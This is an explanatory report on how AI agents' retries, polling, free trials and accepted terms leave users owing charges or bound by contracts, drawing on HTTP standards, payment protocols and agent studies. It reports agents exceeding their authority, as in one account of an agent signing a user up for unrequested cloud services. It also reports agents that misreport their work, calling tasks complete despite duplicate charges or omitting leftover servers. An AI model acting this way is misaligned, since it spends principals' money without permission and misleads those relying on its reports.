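# When an AI agent's routine actions commit its user to charges, renewals and contracts

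## How a routine step becomes a commitment

An AI agent is software built on a language model that acts for a person or organisation, called the principal. It might search the web, fill in forms, sign up for services or pay for things. The principal usually gives the agent a task and lets it choose the steps, some of which can leave the principal owing money or bound by a contract. Even an agent that is working properly may start a subscription to download one file, or accept a long set of terms because a website will not load the next page until someone ticks a box.

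This question now matters in practice because agents can make payments. PYMNTS's *Consumer AI Agents Put the Subscription Economy on Notice* (2026) describes consumer agents with access to inboxes, browsers and payment accounts. In *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, Stern and Greenwood call such software "transactional agents", meaning systems that make monetary or contractual commitments without a human reviewing each one.

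In the older, legal sense, an agent is a person who agrees to act for a principal and under the principal's control. An AI agent is software, which does not agree to anything. As Stern and Greenwood point out, software is also not a legal entity, so it can neither owe damages nor be a party to a contract. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) adds that the law deters human agents from exceeding their instructions partly by making them pay when they do, a threat that does not deter a program. Any debt created by an AI agent's sign-up must therefore fall on a person or company.

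### How an agent acts

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, defines an agent as a model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Tools separate an agent from a chatbot, because a language model by itself only produces text. To do anything else, it makes a tool call, one request to outside software, such as a search, a payment or a sign-up.

Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes how a model uses tools. A developer gives the model a list of tools and their inputs. The model reads the user's message and writes a structured request containing a tool's name and input values. Other software carries out the request and returns the result. The model reads the result and either requests another tool or stops. A sizable task takes many rounds of this loop, and the user may see only the last one.

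A request to look up the weather and a request to place an order have the same form, a name with some values attached. Unless a developer has built in a difference, the software that runs the requests handles a purchase the same way it handles a lookup.

Agents also repeat steps without a fresh instruction. A retry is a request sent again because the first attempt failed or seemed to fail. Much retrying is done by ordinary program code rather than by the model, because programmers have long written software to try again when connections drop or servers are overloaded. Anthropic's *Python SDK*, the library Python programs use to reach the company's models, resends a request up to twice by default after a lost connection, a server error or a timeout. AWS's *Retries* describes a preview version of the Python library for Amazon's cloud services, which allows three attempts in all and can retry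 even when no response came back.

Those defaults apply to calls to Anthropic and Amazon, not to shops, but a developer can easily build a purchasing tool that works the same way. The model also retries. According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, when a tool rejects a request as invalid, Claude will correct it and try again two or three times before apologising to the user.

An agent can repeat a search without harm, but if it retries a purchase after getting no response, it may buy the same thing twice, because the first order may have gone through. The same can happen after an error message. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) restates an old lesson of distributed computing, that an operation may have succeeded even though the caller received an error.

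Polling means checking a service at intervals to see whether something has changed. Users can ask for it without realizing. "Tell me when it's ready" sounds like a request for one message, but if the service doesn't send notices, the agent has to keep checking. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026) recommends polling as a simple way to deal with outside systems, with the agent reacting to whatever changed. In Claude Code, the company's coding agent, the user can set an interval of one minute or longer. If the user sets none, according to Anthropic's *Run prompts on a schedule*, Claude picks a delay of between one minute and one hour after each check, depending on what it found. These repeating checks expire after seven days, to limit how long a forgotten one can run. Every check adds to a bill if the service or the model behind the agent charges by use.

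Developers' instructions can also encourage an agent to act without asking. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* offers sample prompts for developers who want the model to work unsupervised. One begins "Bias towards action" and tells the model to persist until it has finished the task. Another tells it to take the next step itself when it would otherwise hand a routine decision back to the user. OpenAI offers these prompts because the larger GPT-6.2 model may propose a step and wait for confirmation when a user's intent is unclear. The prompts also say that the model must have authorisation for what it does, and that it should stop if the task changes significantly in scope, if it gets stuck, if the user has a decision to make, or before it does anything irreversible or destructive. They do not mention money, so the model has to judge for itself whether a small purchase is irreversible or a subscription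 changes the scope of a task.

### The four forms of commitment

A commitment is anything that leaves the principal owing money or bound by terms. It can take four forms, and a single click can create several at once.

The simplest commitment is a one-off charge. The agent buys something with the user's card, and the user owes nothing further. The amount is usually on the screen before the agent acts.

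A metered service, such as cloud computing or access to a language model, bills by use, so the total charge is not fixed when the agent opens the account or switches on the machine. The amount the user owes depends on how heavily the agent uses the service and on when somebody turns it off.

Once an agent signs up for a service that renews automatically, perhaps through a free trial, the contract continues and the seller charges the customer each month or year until the customer cancels. These later charges require no further action, and the agent may have finished its task and stopped running by the time they occur.

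Accepted terms are the conditions of a contract, and they are binding even if no money changes hands that day. This form of commitment is the easiest to overlook because it doesn't appear in a spending report. Three types of clause are common. Under an indemnity, the customer promises to cover the other side's losses if a particular thing goes wrong, such as a lawsuit over how the customer used the data. Under an arbitration clause, the customer gives up the right to go to court, and disputes go to a private arbitrator instead. A minimum term obliges the customer to keep paying for a set period, so a free first week can lead to a year of fees.

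In a well-known 2024 case, Jeffrey Piccolo brought a wrongful-death suit against Disney over the death of his wife, Kanokporn Tangsuan. Disney argued that he could not sue because he had accepted an arbitration clause when he signed up for a one-month trial of the streaming service Disney+ in 2019, and again when he opened an account to buy theme-park tickets (Fortune, 2024). OPB's *Disney wants a wrongful death lawsuit thrown out* (2024) adds that Piccolo believed he had cancelled during the trial, since he could find no later charges. If so, Disney was trying to keep him from a jury by citing a trial that had cost him nothing and that he had cancelled five years earlier. Disney gave way after a public outcry, though *Is Reading the Fine Print Enough?* notes that it still maintained it had the right to insist on arbitration. The episode shows how a company may try to use such a clause, but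 not that a court would have allowed it.

In 2024, a New Jersey appeals court ruled that Georgia and John McGinty, who were badly hurt as passengers in an Uber car, had to take their claims against the company to arbitration (Insurance Journal, 2024). The McGintys said that their daughter, a minor, had accepted the terms on Uber Eats, the company's food-delivery app, while ordering dinner two months before the crash. WBHM's *A court blocks a couple from suing Uber over a car crash* reports Uber's reply that in court the parents could only "surmise" that their daughter had ordered by herself, and notes that the mother's account had also accepted updated terms in 2021. LegalReader's *Court Finds "Uber Eats" Subscription Bars Couple from Suing Over Rideshare Accident* (2024) quotes the court's holding that the clause was valid whether "Georgia or her minor daughter" had agreed to it on the mother's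 phone. The ruling concerned one family's account with one company, and no software agent was involved, but it shows how a tap made to order a meal can govern a claim for serious injury.

### Ability, permission and authority

When an unexpected charge appears, the agent's access to the card is only one of three separate matters to consider. Saying that the agent "had access" is a natural first response, and it is true, but it explains little by itself.

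The first is technical ability, meaning whether the agent can make the payment go through. A saved card, a logged-in account or an API key (a long password that identifies a customer's software to a service) is enough. The service checks that the credential works, but it doesn't check what the user wanted and often can't.

Permission is what the user has agreed to let the agent do. *Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, 2026) distinguishes it from what the paper calls credential authority, which is whether the agent is technically able to transact. In the paper's example, a shopper dislikes stiff, narrow shoes, and an agent finds a discounted pair with a wide toe. The agent can pay and has read the shopper's taste correctly, but it may still lack permission to buy, for instance if the sale is final or the price is above what the shopper normally pays. Many people seem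 to make this distinction. The paper cites a survey of 25,590 people in which 74% would hand over routine shopping tasks but only about one in ten would let the agent complete a purchase alone.

Outsiders can rarely see what a user has permitted an agent to do. A bank, for example, may know what a shopping agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports this problem from a conference of bankers.

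*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) quotes the standard definition of legal authority, a capacity in one person to create legal relations between a principal and third parties. A person can have this authority without the principal's permission. Suppose a café owner introduces a manager to a coffee supplier as the person who handles orders, but has privately told the manager to spend no more than $500. If the manager orders $700 worth, the supplier can probably hold the owner to the order, because the supplier didn't know about the limit and the owner's own words made the manager look authorised. Lawyers call this apparent authority, as opposed to the actual authority that a principal gives. These rules developed for human agents, and it is harder to say how far they apply to software.

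An agent can be able to open an account even when its user hasn't asked for one. Smith (2026), in *An AI Agent Signed Him Up for AWS Services*, describes how Christian Posta, an executive at the software company Solo.io, asked an agent to fix a problem on his computer. The agent fixed it and also signed him up for Amazon cloud services that he had not requested. The story is limited as evidence because it appears in an article about a product that Solo.io released to monitor agents, and the article gives no figure for what the services cost.

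### The data-service example

This invented case includes all of these elements. A small firm tells its agent, "Get September's report from the supplier's data service and tell me when October's is out." The agent then does the following.

1. It ticks a box on the data service's website to accept the terms.
2. It starts a 7-day trial, which becomes a subscription at $49 a month with a 12-month minimum.
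3. It buys the September report for $30.
4. The purchase request times out, and the agent sends it again.
5. It checks for the October report every minute.

In its one-sentence request, the firm did not mention terms, a trial, a price or how often to check, and it did not tell the agent to avoid any of them, so it is unclear which of these steps the firm approved.

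## Retries and duplicate charges

In the data-service example, the agent orders the $30 report, gets no answer in time and sends the order again. The firm may owe $30 or $60, depending on whether the first order went through. Programmers dealt with this problem long before AI agents existed, and web standards already define which requests software can safely repeat.

### Safe and idempotent requests

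Browsers and other programs exchange data with websites through a protocol called HTTP. The current standard is *RFC 9110*, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published in June 2022. Each request specifies a method. GET retrieves a page or file from the server, while POST submits something, such as an order form.

An HTTP method is safe if it is essentially read-only, meaning that the client (the program making the request) neither asks for nor expects any change on the server. GET is safe and POST is not. A method is idempotent if sending the same request several times has the same intended effect as sending it once. All safe methods are idempotent, and so are some that change things. For example, deleting a file is idempotent because the file is gone whether the request is sent once or twice. POST is not idempotent, because submitting the same order form twice may produce two orders.

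A client can automatically resend an idempotent request if the connection drops. For any other request, the standard advises against an automatic retry unless the client knows that repeating that particular request is harmless, or can find out that the server never acted on the original. An agent goes against that advice if it resends a purchase after a timeout without knowing either of these things.

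This distinction also concerns who is responsible for a request's effects. *Safe Methods*, in Connected: Internet Encyclopedia, reproduces a passage on this from RFC 2068, the 1997 version of the standard. According to the passage, programmers should remember that their software represents the user, and should let users know about actions that might have unexpected significance. It adds that a server might do something extra in response to a GET, but that users cannot be held accountable for side effects they did not request. Similarly, Holtman (1998), in *The Safe Response Header Field*, defines an unsafe request as one that causes side effects for which the user will be held accountable.

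The 2022 text keeps the idea but replaces the user in that sentence with the client, which "did not request that additional behavior and cannot be held accountable for it". The standard's example is a click on a web advertisement. The click counts as safe even though it often charges an advertising account, in which case someone other than the person clicking pays.

Engineers took the principle to mean that nobody should have to pay for following a link. *Safe interactions*, a 2004 talk from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), another standards body, includes the rule that "agents do not incur obligations by retrieving a representation". An agent here is any program that acts for a user, including an ordinary browser, and retrieving a representation is roughly what happens when a page loads. Under this rule, it is wrong to publish a link that charges a credit card when followed, since search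 engines follow links too. In 1996, Roy Fielding, later an editor of RFC 9110, emailed a developer who had built GET requests that were not safe to repeat. Fielding wrote that the developer was accepting personal responsibility for any resulting loss of property.

### When reading costs money

In 2002 the programmer Elliotte Rusty Harold worried that the no-obligation rule would prevent websites from ever charging by the page. de hÓra (2002) replied that "obligation" had only a technical meaning in the rule, and that court rulings already contradicted the rule outside engineering. As that reply suggests, all of these texts are guidance for building software and do not determine who owes a debt.

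Websites can now charge by the page. The x402 protocol lets software pay for web requests one at a time, using HTTP status code 402, "Payment Required". HTTP's designers had reserved the code, but nobody had standardised it for common use, according to the IETF's draft standard *Payment Auth Scheme* (2026).

According to Nevermined's *Agentic Payments & Settlement*, a vendor's guide, the agent's software asks for a file, and the server answers with code 402 and its payment terms. The software then prepares a payment authorisation and sends the same request again with the authorisation attached, which makes the purchase a retry. In MPP, a similar protocol, both the free request and the paid one use GET, which HTTP classes as safe because it is meant only for reading data.

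A program that treats every GET as safe to repeat could therefore spend money each time it repeats one. The old argument about responsibility also doesn't help the user much, because it covered side effects that nobody had requested, such as an entry in the server's log. With x402, the agent's software requests the charge by attaching a payment, even if the user only asked it to look something up.

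The x402 documentation describes an extension, payment-identifier, that lets a client retry without paying twice. However, extensions are optional, so a buyer cannot assume that a given seller supports it. *x402-lifecycle-fsm* (2026), an individual's IETF draft proposal, notes that the base protocol defines the three messages that buyer and seller exchange, but not the states a payment passes through before and after them. If the connection fails halfway, two sellers could reasonably treat the unfinished payment differently.

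Agents often reach paid services through tools, which have their own version of these labels. In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, a developer can give a tool a read-only hint, meaning that it doesn't modify its environment, or an idempotent hint, meaning that calling it again with the same inputs has no additional effect. The software running the agent might then skip the confirmation dialog for a read-only tool or retry an idempotent one after a failure (Model Context Protocol, 2026). If a tool has no hints, the software should assume that it changes things and is not safe to repeat, but many developers leave the hints out and not all software follows these cautious defaults.

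A dishonest developer can mark a tool that deletes files as read-only, so under the protocol's rules, client software should distrust hints from untrusted servers. An honest hint can also mislead where money is involved, because none of the protocol's four behavioural hints concerns cost. A paid lookup may change nothing in the seller's database, so its developer could fairly call it read-only, and an agent's software might then run it without asking. The idempotent hint would not warn against running the lookup twice, because it has meaning only for tools that are not read-only, according to the documentation of Phantom, a software library for MCP.

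### What a timeout leaves open

A timeout tells the agent only that it has stopped waiting for an answer. When the order for the $30 report times out, any of these may be true:

- The order never reached the data service. The firm owes nothing, and the agent must send the order again to get the report.
- The service charged the card, but its reply got lost on the way back. A second order would buy the report twice.
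- The order is sitting in a queue at the service. The charge will go through later, perhaps in a minute and perhaps in an hour.

The agent sees the same error in every case, but it can check the firm's order history if the service provides one. If the $30 charge is there, the agent should stop. If the history is empty, the order may have been lost or may still be in the queue. Until the agent knows which, any budget for the task should treat the $30 as spent.

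Some services also take time to update their records. A charge may take two minutes to appear in the order history, so an agent that checks immediately may wrongly conclude that the order failed.

### How often agents repeat an action

In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live* (2026), Jiapeng Li of Microsoft measured how current models handle this uncertainty. Li built a test environment called LIMBO with six simulated services for social media posts, billing, support tickets, email, a database and software deployment. The agents carried out ordinary office tasks, such as charging two or three customers for an invoice and then notifying the finance team by email. Each instruction ended with a request that every action happen exactly once.

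Li then made the services fail in twelve ways. Some failures were unambiguous, such as a refusal because the agent had sent too many requests. Others hid what had happened. The service might carry out a request but lose the reply, return an error for an action that had succeeded, complete half of a batch, or carry out a request after the agent had stopped waiting. In another type, the network delivered a request twice and the agent saw only a normal success message.

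Li ran 25,930 trials with nine models from five companies. A ledger recorded everything the services did, and a program graded each trial against it. A double charge counted as a duplicate even if the agent noticed and refunded it.

The six strongest models, which Li calls frontier models, did very well when they could check whether an action had gone through. After a timeout in which the service had acted but the reply was lost, they repeated the action in only 0.5% of episodes, because they nearly always checked first. They were less careful after a misleading error message, repeating the action in 8% of episodes. Two weaker models repeated it in 18% of episodes after a lost reply and 47% after a misleading error.

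When the original request was still in progress, the same frontier models created duplicates in 56% of episodes. They checked, found nothing and sent the request again, and then both requests went through. When the network delivered a request twice, the rate was 74%. More care after sending the request could not have prevented these duplicates, because the agent never saw an error.

An agent's own report is a poor way to find these mistakes. Li found that the agent reported the task as completed in 90% of the 1,279 episodes in the main experiment that contained a duplicate. In 80% of them, it also listed no action with an uncertain outcome. A firm that read only the agent's summary would usually have no reason to look for a second charge.

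Several of the results depend on test details that would differ in ordinary use. For example, Li's prompt told the models to do everything exactly once, an instruction few people give an assistant. When Li removed it for six of the models, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% in the cases that a check could resolve, and from 58% to 71% when the request was still in progress. Most of the increase in the resolvable cases came from weaker models.

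The headline rates also combine payments with posts, emails and other actions. LIMBO's billing service, unlike most of the others, accepted idempotency keys, which are labels an agent sends with a request so that the service carries it out at most once, however many times it arrives. Frontier models attached a key, without being told to, in 98% of episodes where the service accepted one. When the service had acted despite an apparent failure, such actions were duplicated in only 1.5% of episodes. So the 56% and 74% are closer to what might happen with a seller that offers no such protection, and are not estimates of how often an agent will charge a card twice.

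Ordinary program code can also create duplicates even when a model is cautious. Li tested a software layer that automatically resent failed requests up to three times, much as many programming libraries do by default. The share of episodes in which everything happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%, because the software created duplicates before the model could check anything.

### Why checking first cannot guarantee a single charge

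Li proves that the failures with pending requests do not come from a lack of intelligence. In the proof, the service accepts no keys and the agent can act only on what it observes. Li compares two situations that look identical to the agent at first.

Suppose the order for the report times out at time t₀. Either the order is *lost* and will never go through, or it is *late* and will go through after a further delay of δ. Let λ be the time a completed charge takes to appear in the order history, which may be zero. The agent follows some rule for when to check, wait or resend, and if the order is lost, the agent always gets the report within a time T by following it.

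Li argues in four steps that if δ is longer than T + λ, an agent following the same rule always buys the report twice in the late situation.

1. In the lost situation, the original order will never produce a report. The agent can get one only by ordering again, so its rule must resend the order at some point before t₀ + T.
2. In the late situation, the original charge has not yet happened at that point. Every check the agent makes before then comes back empty, just as it would if the order were lost.
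3. The agent has seen the same things in both situations, and its rule depends only on what it sees. It therefore resends the order in the late situation too.
4. The second order goes through, and the original goes through at t₀ + δ. The firm has paid $60.

For instance, an agent might check the order history every minute and reorder if it is still empty after ten minutes. It would then pay twice whenever an order stayed in the queue for eleven minutes. If it waited an hour instead, it would still pay twice for orders that took longer than that. An agent that never resent an order would avoid duplicates, but it would fail to get the report whenever the order was lost. The agent can also stop and ask a person, which is often the right choice, but the person would have the same uncertainty unless they could find out more from the seller.

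The agent can avoid this result if it knows the longest time, Δ, that an order can stay pending. It waits until t₀ + Δ + λ and then checks for the charge. If the charge still hasn't appeared, it never will, and reordering is safe. But few services publish such a limit, and none of the services in LIMBO did.

Li tested how well waiting works. When pending requests always went through after 90 seconds, software that waited two minutes before checking got everything right in 99% of episodes. When the delay varied between 40 seconds and two hours, even software that waited an hour got everything right in only 84% of episodes, and the average episode took about 50 minutes.

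The models were not good at deciding for themselves how long to wait. In 123 episodes of the main experiment, agents waited at least a minute and then resent a request that was still pending, and every one of those episodes ended in a duplicate. Nearly all involved services whose records lagged. The agents allowed for the documented lag but counted it from the error message, although it would begin only once the pending request went through.

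Being able to check whether an action had gone through could even make duplicates more common. Frontier models duplicated 28% of the actions they could check in up-to-date records, but only 13% of those they couldn't check. When they couldn't check, they usually asked the simulated human operator, who could see what had happened, whereas models that could check relied on the empty result. Li saw a similar effect when a safety layer told one model that the layer would verify each action before any retry. The model then asked for help less often, and its duplicates on pending requests rose from 50% to 71%.

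### Why reusing one key works

An idempotency key lets an agent retry an order without knowing whether the first attempt went through. Before ordering the report, the agent creates a label such as "order-4817" and sends it with the request. If the request times out, the agent sends it again with the same label. If the service has already processed order-4817, it returns the original result and does not charge the card again.

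The agent keeps sending the request with the same key until it gets an acknowledgement. The proof that this works assumes that the service carries out the request for each key at most once and answers repeats with the original outcome. For a batch of actions, it also assumes that the service resumes where it stopped.

- The service cannot charge twice. Every copy of the order has the same key, including one still in the queue and one that the network delivered twice, so at most one copy can have an effect.
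- The service must charge once. The agent keeps trying until the service confirms the purchase, and it can only confirm a purchase that has happened.

The charge therefore happens exactly once, whether the first order was lost or late, and the agent never has to find out which. The agent does need to receive an acknowledgement eventually, and the service has to keep the key for as long as an old copy of the order might still arrive.

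Li tested this by changing the simulated services so that every action that was unsafe to repeat accepted a key. The overall duplicate rate for four models fell from 28% to 4%, even though nobody told the agents to use the keys. The reduction was largest for the failures that checking could not solve.

| What happened to the request | Duplicates with the original services | Duplicates with keys available everywhere |
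|---|---|---|
| Carried out, but the reply was lost | 9% | 4% |
| Carried out, but the service returned an error | 21% | 6% |
| Half of a batch carried out before the timeout | 25% | 0% |
| Still pending at the timeout | 61% | 9% |
| Delivered twice by the network | 74% | 7% |

The remaining duplicates came from agents that used the keys wrongly. Li examined the episodes in which an agent resent a request that was still pending. In 432 episodes the agent reused the original key, and none produced a duplicate. In another 56 it had sent its first attempt without a key, and 68% of those produced duplicates. In two episodes the agent created a new key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both produced duplicates. A key that changes on each attempt does not prevent duplicates, because the service cannot match the retry to the original request.

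The exact percentages warrant caution because the services were simulations, Li chose the distribution of delays, and Li added the experiment with keys everywhere after registering the study's original plan. The underlying result is better supported because it follows from the proof and matches how payment companies already handle the problem. LIMBO's billing keys copied those of Stripe, a large payment processor.

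The main obstacle is that the seller has to support idempotency keys. Jena and Dalal (2024), in *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*, proposed a standard HTTP header for the key, so that a client wouldn't have to learn each service's own method. An agent that orders by filling in a web form may have nowhere to put a key, and would then have to rely on checking, waiting and asking.

### How to choose the key

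Since everything depends on using the same key for the same purchase, the way an agent's software creates keys matters a good deal. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* proposes computing the key from the action itself:

k = hash(agent_id, action_type, payload, timestamp_bucket)

A hash is a function that turns its inputs into a short code, always giving the same code for the same inputs. The payload is the content of the request, such as the item and the price. The timestamp bucket is a window of time, so all requests made between, for example, 10:00 and 10:05 share one value. This recipe is attractive because the software can recompute the key when it needs it again, so it doesn't have to store anything.

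That is also where the recipe can fail. Suppose the windows last five minutes and the agent orders the $30 report at 10:04:50. The order times out, and the agent orders again at 10:05:20. The second order falls in a new window, so the hash gives a new key. The data service treats the retry as a separate purchase and charges another $30.

The paper's procedure avoids this within a single call, because it computes the key once and passes it to every attempt. A duplicate charge is still possible if the software recomputes the key. The program might crash and restart, or the wrapper might stop retrying and report a failure, after which the model tries the purchase again. If the model phrased the second request slightly differently, it would also get a new key, even within the same window.

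The opposite mistake, treating a new order as a repeat, is also possible. Suppose the firm wants two licences for the same report and the agent orders them one minute apart. If both orders fall in the same window, they have the same key, so the service returns the first order's result instead of processing the second. The agent may well then tell the firm that it has bought both licences.

A longer window reduces the risk of double charges but blocks more purchases that the firm wants. Suppose the window lasts w and the first order arrives at a random moment within it. A retry after a shorter time d has probability d/w of falling into the next window, where it gets a new key and risks a double charge. A wanted second purchase after a time g, also shorter than w, has probability 1 − g/w of falling into the same window and being lost. With a five-minute window, a retry after 30 seconds gets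 a new key 10% of the time, and a wanted purchase after one minute is lost 80% of the time. With a one-hour window, these probabilities are about 0.8% and 98%.

A better method is to create one key for each purchase the agent intends to make, save it before the first attempt, and reuse it until the outcome is clear. Li similarly recommends that the software around the model keep one key per intended action and replace any new key the model supplies on a retry. Two orders for the same report can be identical in every detail, so someone still has to decide whether the second is a retry or a new purchase, based on what the user wanted.

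*Verified Tool Calls* tested its recipe with only one small model, Google's Gemini Flash-Lite, on two simulated office tasks, so it gives limited evidence of how well the recipe works. The main comparison was between an agent that checked before retrying and used keys, and one told to retry without checking and to leave out keys. At the highest rate of faults, the share of runs with duplicates fell from 72% to 20% on one task and from 76% to 20% on the other. No version of the agent used keys without also checking, so we can't tell from these figures how much the keys contributed. A separate comparison suggested that checking accounted for most of the reduction. An agent that checked and never retried had duplicates in about 20% of runs, against about 28% for one that checked and then retried if necessary.

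### Sellers who ask to be paid twice

The discussion so far assumes an honest seller and an unreliable connection. A dishonest seller can ask for the money again, and an idempotency key does not prevent this because the seller runs the service that is supposed to recognise the key.

In *Agent Money Benchmark*, Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026) tested whether agents would notice. They gave 12 models a budget and 80 tasks that involved buying data, such as share prices needed to value a company, from simulated sellers. The payments were real and were made through x402 in a digital currency tied to the dollar. Some sellers tried to overcharge, for example by quoting a price above the one they had listed or by asking for a second payment for data that the agent had already bought.

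Agents paid again in 52 of the 108 cases where a seller asked them to, the highest rate of any trap in the benchmark. By comparison, they accepted an inflated price in 60 of 343 cases. The results differed greatly between models, even those from the same company. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine of its repeat charges, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine. Five of the 12 models never paid twice for the same data.

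One task that the paper describes in detail makes the failure look less clear-cut. Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet had each made twelve purchases at $0.001 when a seller asked to be paid again for a company filing it had already sold them. Opus refused and bought the filing from a different seller for $0.010. Sonnet paid the original seller another $0.001. Sonnet failed the task for making a duplicate payment, but it spent $0.013 in total, while Opus spent $0.022.

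A client who cared only about that afternoon's bill would prefer what Sonnet did. The case for refusing is that an agent that pays whenever asked encourages sellers to keep asking, which could become expensive at ordinary prices. The experiment used only tiny sums, so it can't show whether the models would behave differently with $30 or $3,000 at stake. It also ran each model only once on each task. Its authors work for BlockRun, which operates the gateway that connected the study to the models, so they have a commercial interest in the area.

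Chen and colleagues recommend that an agent compare each quote with the listed price and check its receipts before it pays. Ordinary software could do much of this without the model's judgement, for instance by blocking a payment when the agent already holds a receipt for the same item from the same seller. The rule would need exceptions for a firm that wants a second licence, and for an honest seller who asks again after a failed connection because the money never arrived. The agent must check whether its first payment settled to tell an honest request from a dishonest one. With x402 it should do this before paying again, because it cannot reverse the payment afterwards.

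## Polling, loops and runaway cloud bills

The supplier in the data-service example publishes one report a month. If the agent checks for October's report every minute for 30 days, it checks 43,200 times, and nearly every check finds nothing. The firm may pay for every check, because each one sends text to a language model billed by the amount of text it reads. Each check may also keep a rented server running that would otherwise shut down. When an agent sets up cloud machines, a failed attempt can add further charges by leaving machines running while the agent tries again.

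### What one check costs

A language model keeps no record of a conversation between steps, so the software around it resends the whole context every time: the instructions, the list of tools, the earlier messages and the results so far. Providers measure this text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. Relux Works' *Why Codex burns a weekly limit in a day* explains that the cost of a job is the number of steps times the size of the context, however trivial each step is.

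If the agent's context is 50,000 tokens long and the model costs $3 per million tokens, each check costs $0.15, even if the answer is a single word. The firm's bill therefore depends almost entirely on how often the agent checks.

| Interval between checks | Cost per day | Cost over 30 days | Average delay in noticing the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | $216 | $6,480 | 30 seconds |
| 30 minutes | $7.20 | $216 | 15 minutes |
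| 1 hour | $3.60 | $108 | 30 minutes |
| 1 day | $0.15 | $4.50 | 12 hours |

A daily check is enough for a monthly report that costs $30, but the firm left the interval to the agent. If the checks had a built-in seven-day expiry, as Claude Code's do, the firm would still lose $1,512 at the one-minute rate, instead of $6,480.

Real bills can be much lower or higher than these. Providers usually discount text they have recently processed and kept in a cache. Relux Works, a software company, found that 97.8% of the input tokens in its records came from the cache, for which OpenAI charges a tenth of the normal price. At that rate, a check every minute would cost about $22 a day. But putting text into the cache can cost extra. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal price, and if an agent starts a new session for every check, that charge may apply each time, bringing the bill to $270 a day.

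Caching can also fail without anyone noticing. LiteLLM, which makes software that forwards requests to model providers, reported that two of its releases broke caching for some Claude Code users between July 4 and 10, 2026, and classed the fault as a "silent cost regression". Those users' agents could have cost more than they did the week before without behaving any differently.

The context may grow as well. If all the checks take place in one conversation, each adds a request and a result to the transcript, and every later check sends them again. With a starting context of C tokens and a further a tokens added per check, n checks send

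nC + a·n(n − 1)/2

tokens in total. For C = 50,000 and a = 200, a day of one-minute checks sends 279 million tokens instead of 72 million, and costs about $838 before any discount.

Some cloud servers and databases shut down when idle and charge only while they run. Suppose the agent records its checks in a rented database that costs $0.50 an hour and shuts down after five minutes without a request. One check a day costs about four cents. If the agent checks every minute, the database never shuts down and costs $12 a day. The charge would look like ordinary database use on the bill, and the firm might not connect it with the agent.

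A firm can avoid most of this by not using a model to wait. The agent could ask the supplier to email when the report is out, then do nothing until the email arrives. If the supplier doesn't send notices, a few lines of ordinary code can check the page every hour and call the model only when something has changed. The page requests cost next to nothing, and the model reads its 50,000 tokens once.

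### Heartbeats

Many people who run a personal agent have it wake at intervals to check for tasks. OpenClaw, a popular program for running such agents, calls this a heartbeat. Its users have published several accounts of what heartbeats and other scheduled checks cost them.

*The $150/Day Wake-Up Call*, a post that an agent's owner published in the agent's voice, describes a $150 bill for one day. The agent checked the weather every 10 minutes, ran a heartbeat every 30 minutes and checked email every hour. Each scheduled session began by caching a system prompt of about 54,000 tokens, which cost about $0.20. The post attributes the bill to these cache charges, but the three schedules add up to 216 sessions a day, which would cost only about $43 to start. The rest must have come from other scheduled jobs or from what the agent did during the sessions.

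The other reported losses are smaller. Notebookcheck, a technology site, repeats one user's report of losing $18.75 overnight to about 25 heartbeats that each sent 120,000 tokens to an expensive model. *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson* mentions people losing $20 in a night to a misconfigured heartbeat. Its author had spent more than $400 on Claude the previous week through normal use of the agent, so a $20 loss might not stand out on the bill.

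A heartbeat can also lead an agent to invent work. In *Part 3. OpenClaw Heartbeat Gone Wrong*, the agent woke at 3 a.m. and found its task file empty. Its instructions also told it to look for things to do, so it reread its notes, checked the weather and tidied its memory files. Another instruction told it to check the session's size after every response and archive material if it exceeded 200,000 tokens. Checking and archiving both made the session longer, which triggered more of each. The agent produced 21 responses and used 2.4 million tokens. This cost only $1.29, but nothing in the instructions would have stopped the same loop on a more expensive model or over a longer period.

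Slowing the heartbeat may not reduce the bill much. The blogger brtkwr reports in *Reducing OpenClaw token usage* that doing so barely changed it. The main cost came from long-lived sessions that had never been shortened, so every scheduled job and group-chat reply sent its whole growing transcript again. Daily use fell from about 2.2 million tokens to 256,000, mostly because brtkwr shortened transcripts, cleared out old sessions and removed an overlapping job.

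### Agents that wait for other agents

The largest polling costs come from agents that wait for a program or another agent to finish. Relux Works had this problem with goal mode, a feature of OpenAI's coding agent Codex that keeps the agent working until it reaches a goal. One of the company's agents was waiting for several others, and goal mode restarted it 173 times in 48 minutes, sending between 120,000 and 470,000 tokens each time. The loop ended when the model's provider began refusing requests.

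The cause was in the software around the model. Goal mode started a new turn 0.03 seconds after the last one ended, and it treated an agent as waiting only if the agent had just polled a running process. Codex had a tool that lets a model pause, but enabled it by default only for GPT-6 Astra. A model without the tool could do little except check again.

Relux Works estimates that an hour of such waiting used between 83 and 188 million tokens, when about half a million would have been enough. At an illustrative price of $3 per million tokens, with a 90% discount for cached text, that hour would cost $25 to $56 instead of about 15 cents. Of the 3,808 Codex sessions the company examined from July to September 2026, the 52 that used goal mode accounted for half of all input tokens. These figures come from one company with an unusual set-up. It has not published the session records, but it linked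 its claims about the mechanism to Codex's public source code.

One instruction can set off a great deal of this work. In *One turn of our Claude Code agent used 3.57 billion tokens*, the developer rulestack describes a single prompt that ran for 23 hours. The agent created 22 long-lived helper agents, which used about two-thirds of the tokens. Someone who assumes that one prompt means one request would badly underestimate the cost.

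### Failed deployments and the DN42 bill

Failed attempts are more dangerous when an agent rents machines than when it polls. A polling bill stops growing when the checks stop, but charges for rented machines can continue after the agent has finished.

Setting up a cloud service usually takes several steps, such as starting a server, attaching storage and connecting it to a network. Suppose the server costs $2 an hour and the network step fails. An agent might start over under a new name and succeed on its fifth attempt. If it hasn't removed the first four servers, the user pays $240 a day for five servers while using only one. The agent might then truthfully report that the service is working without mentioning the other four servers.

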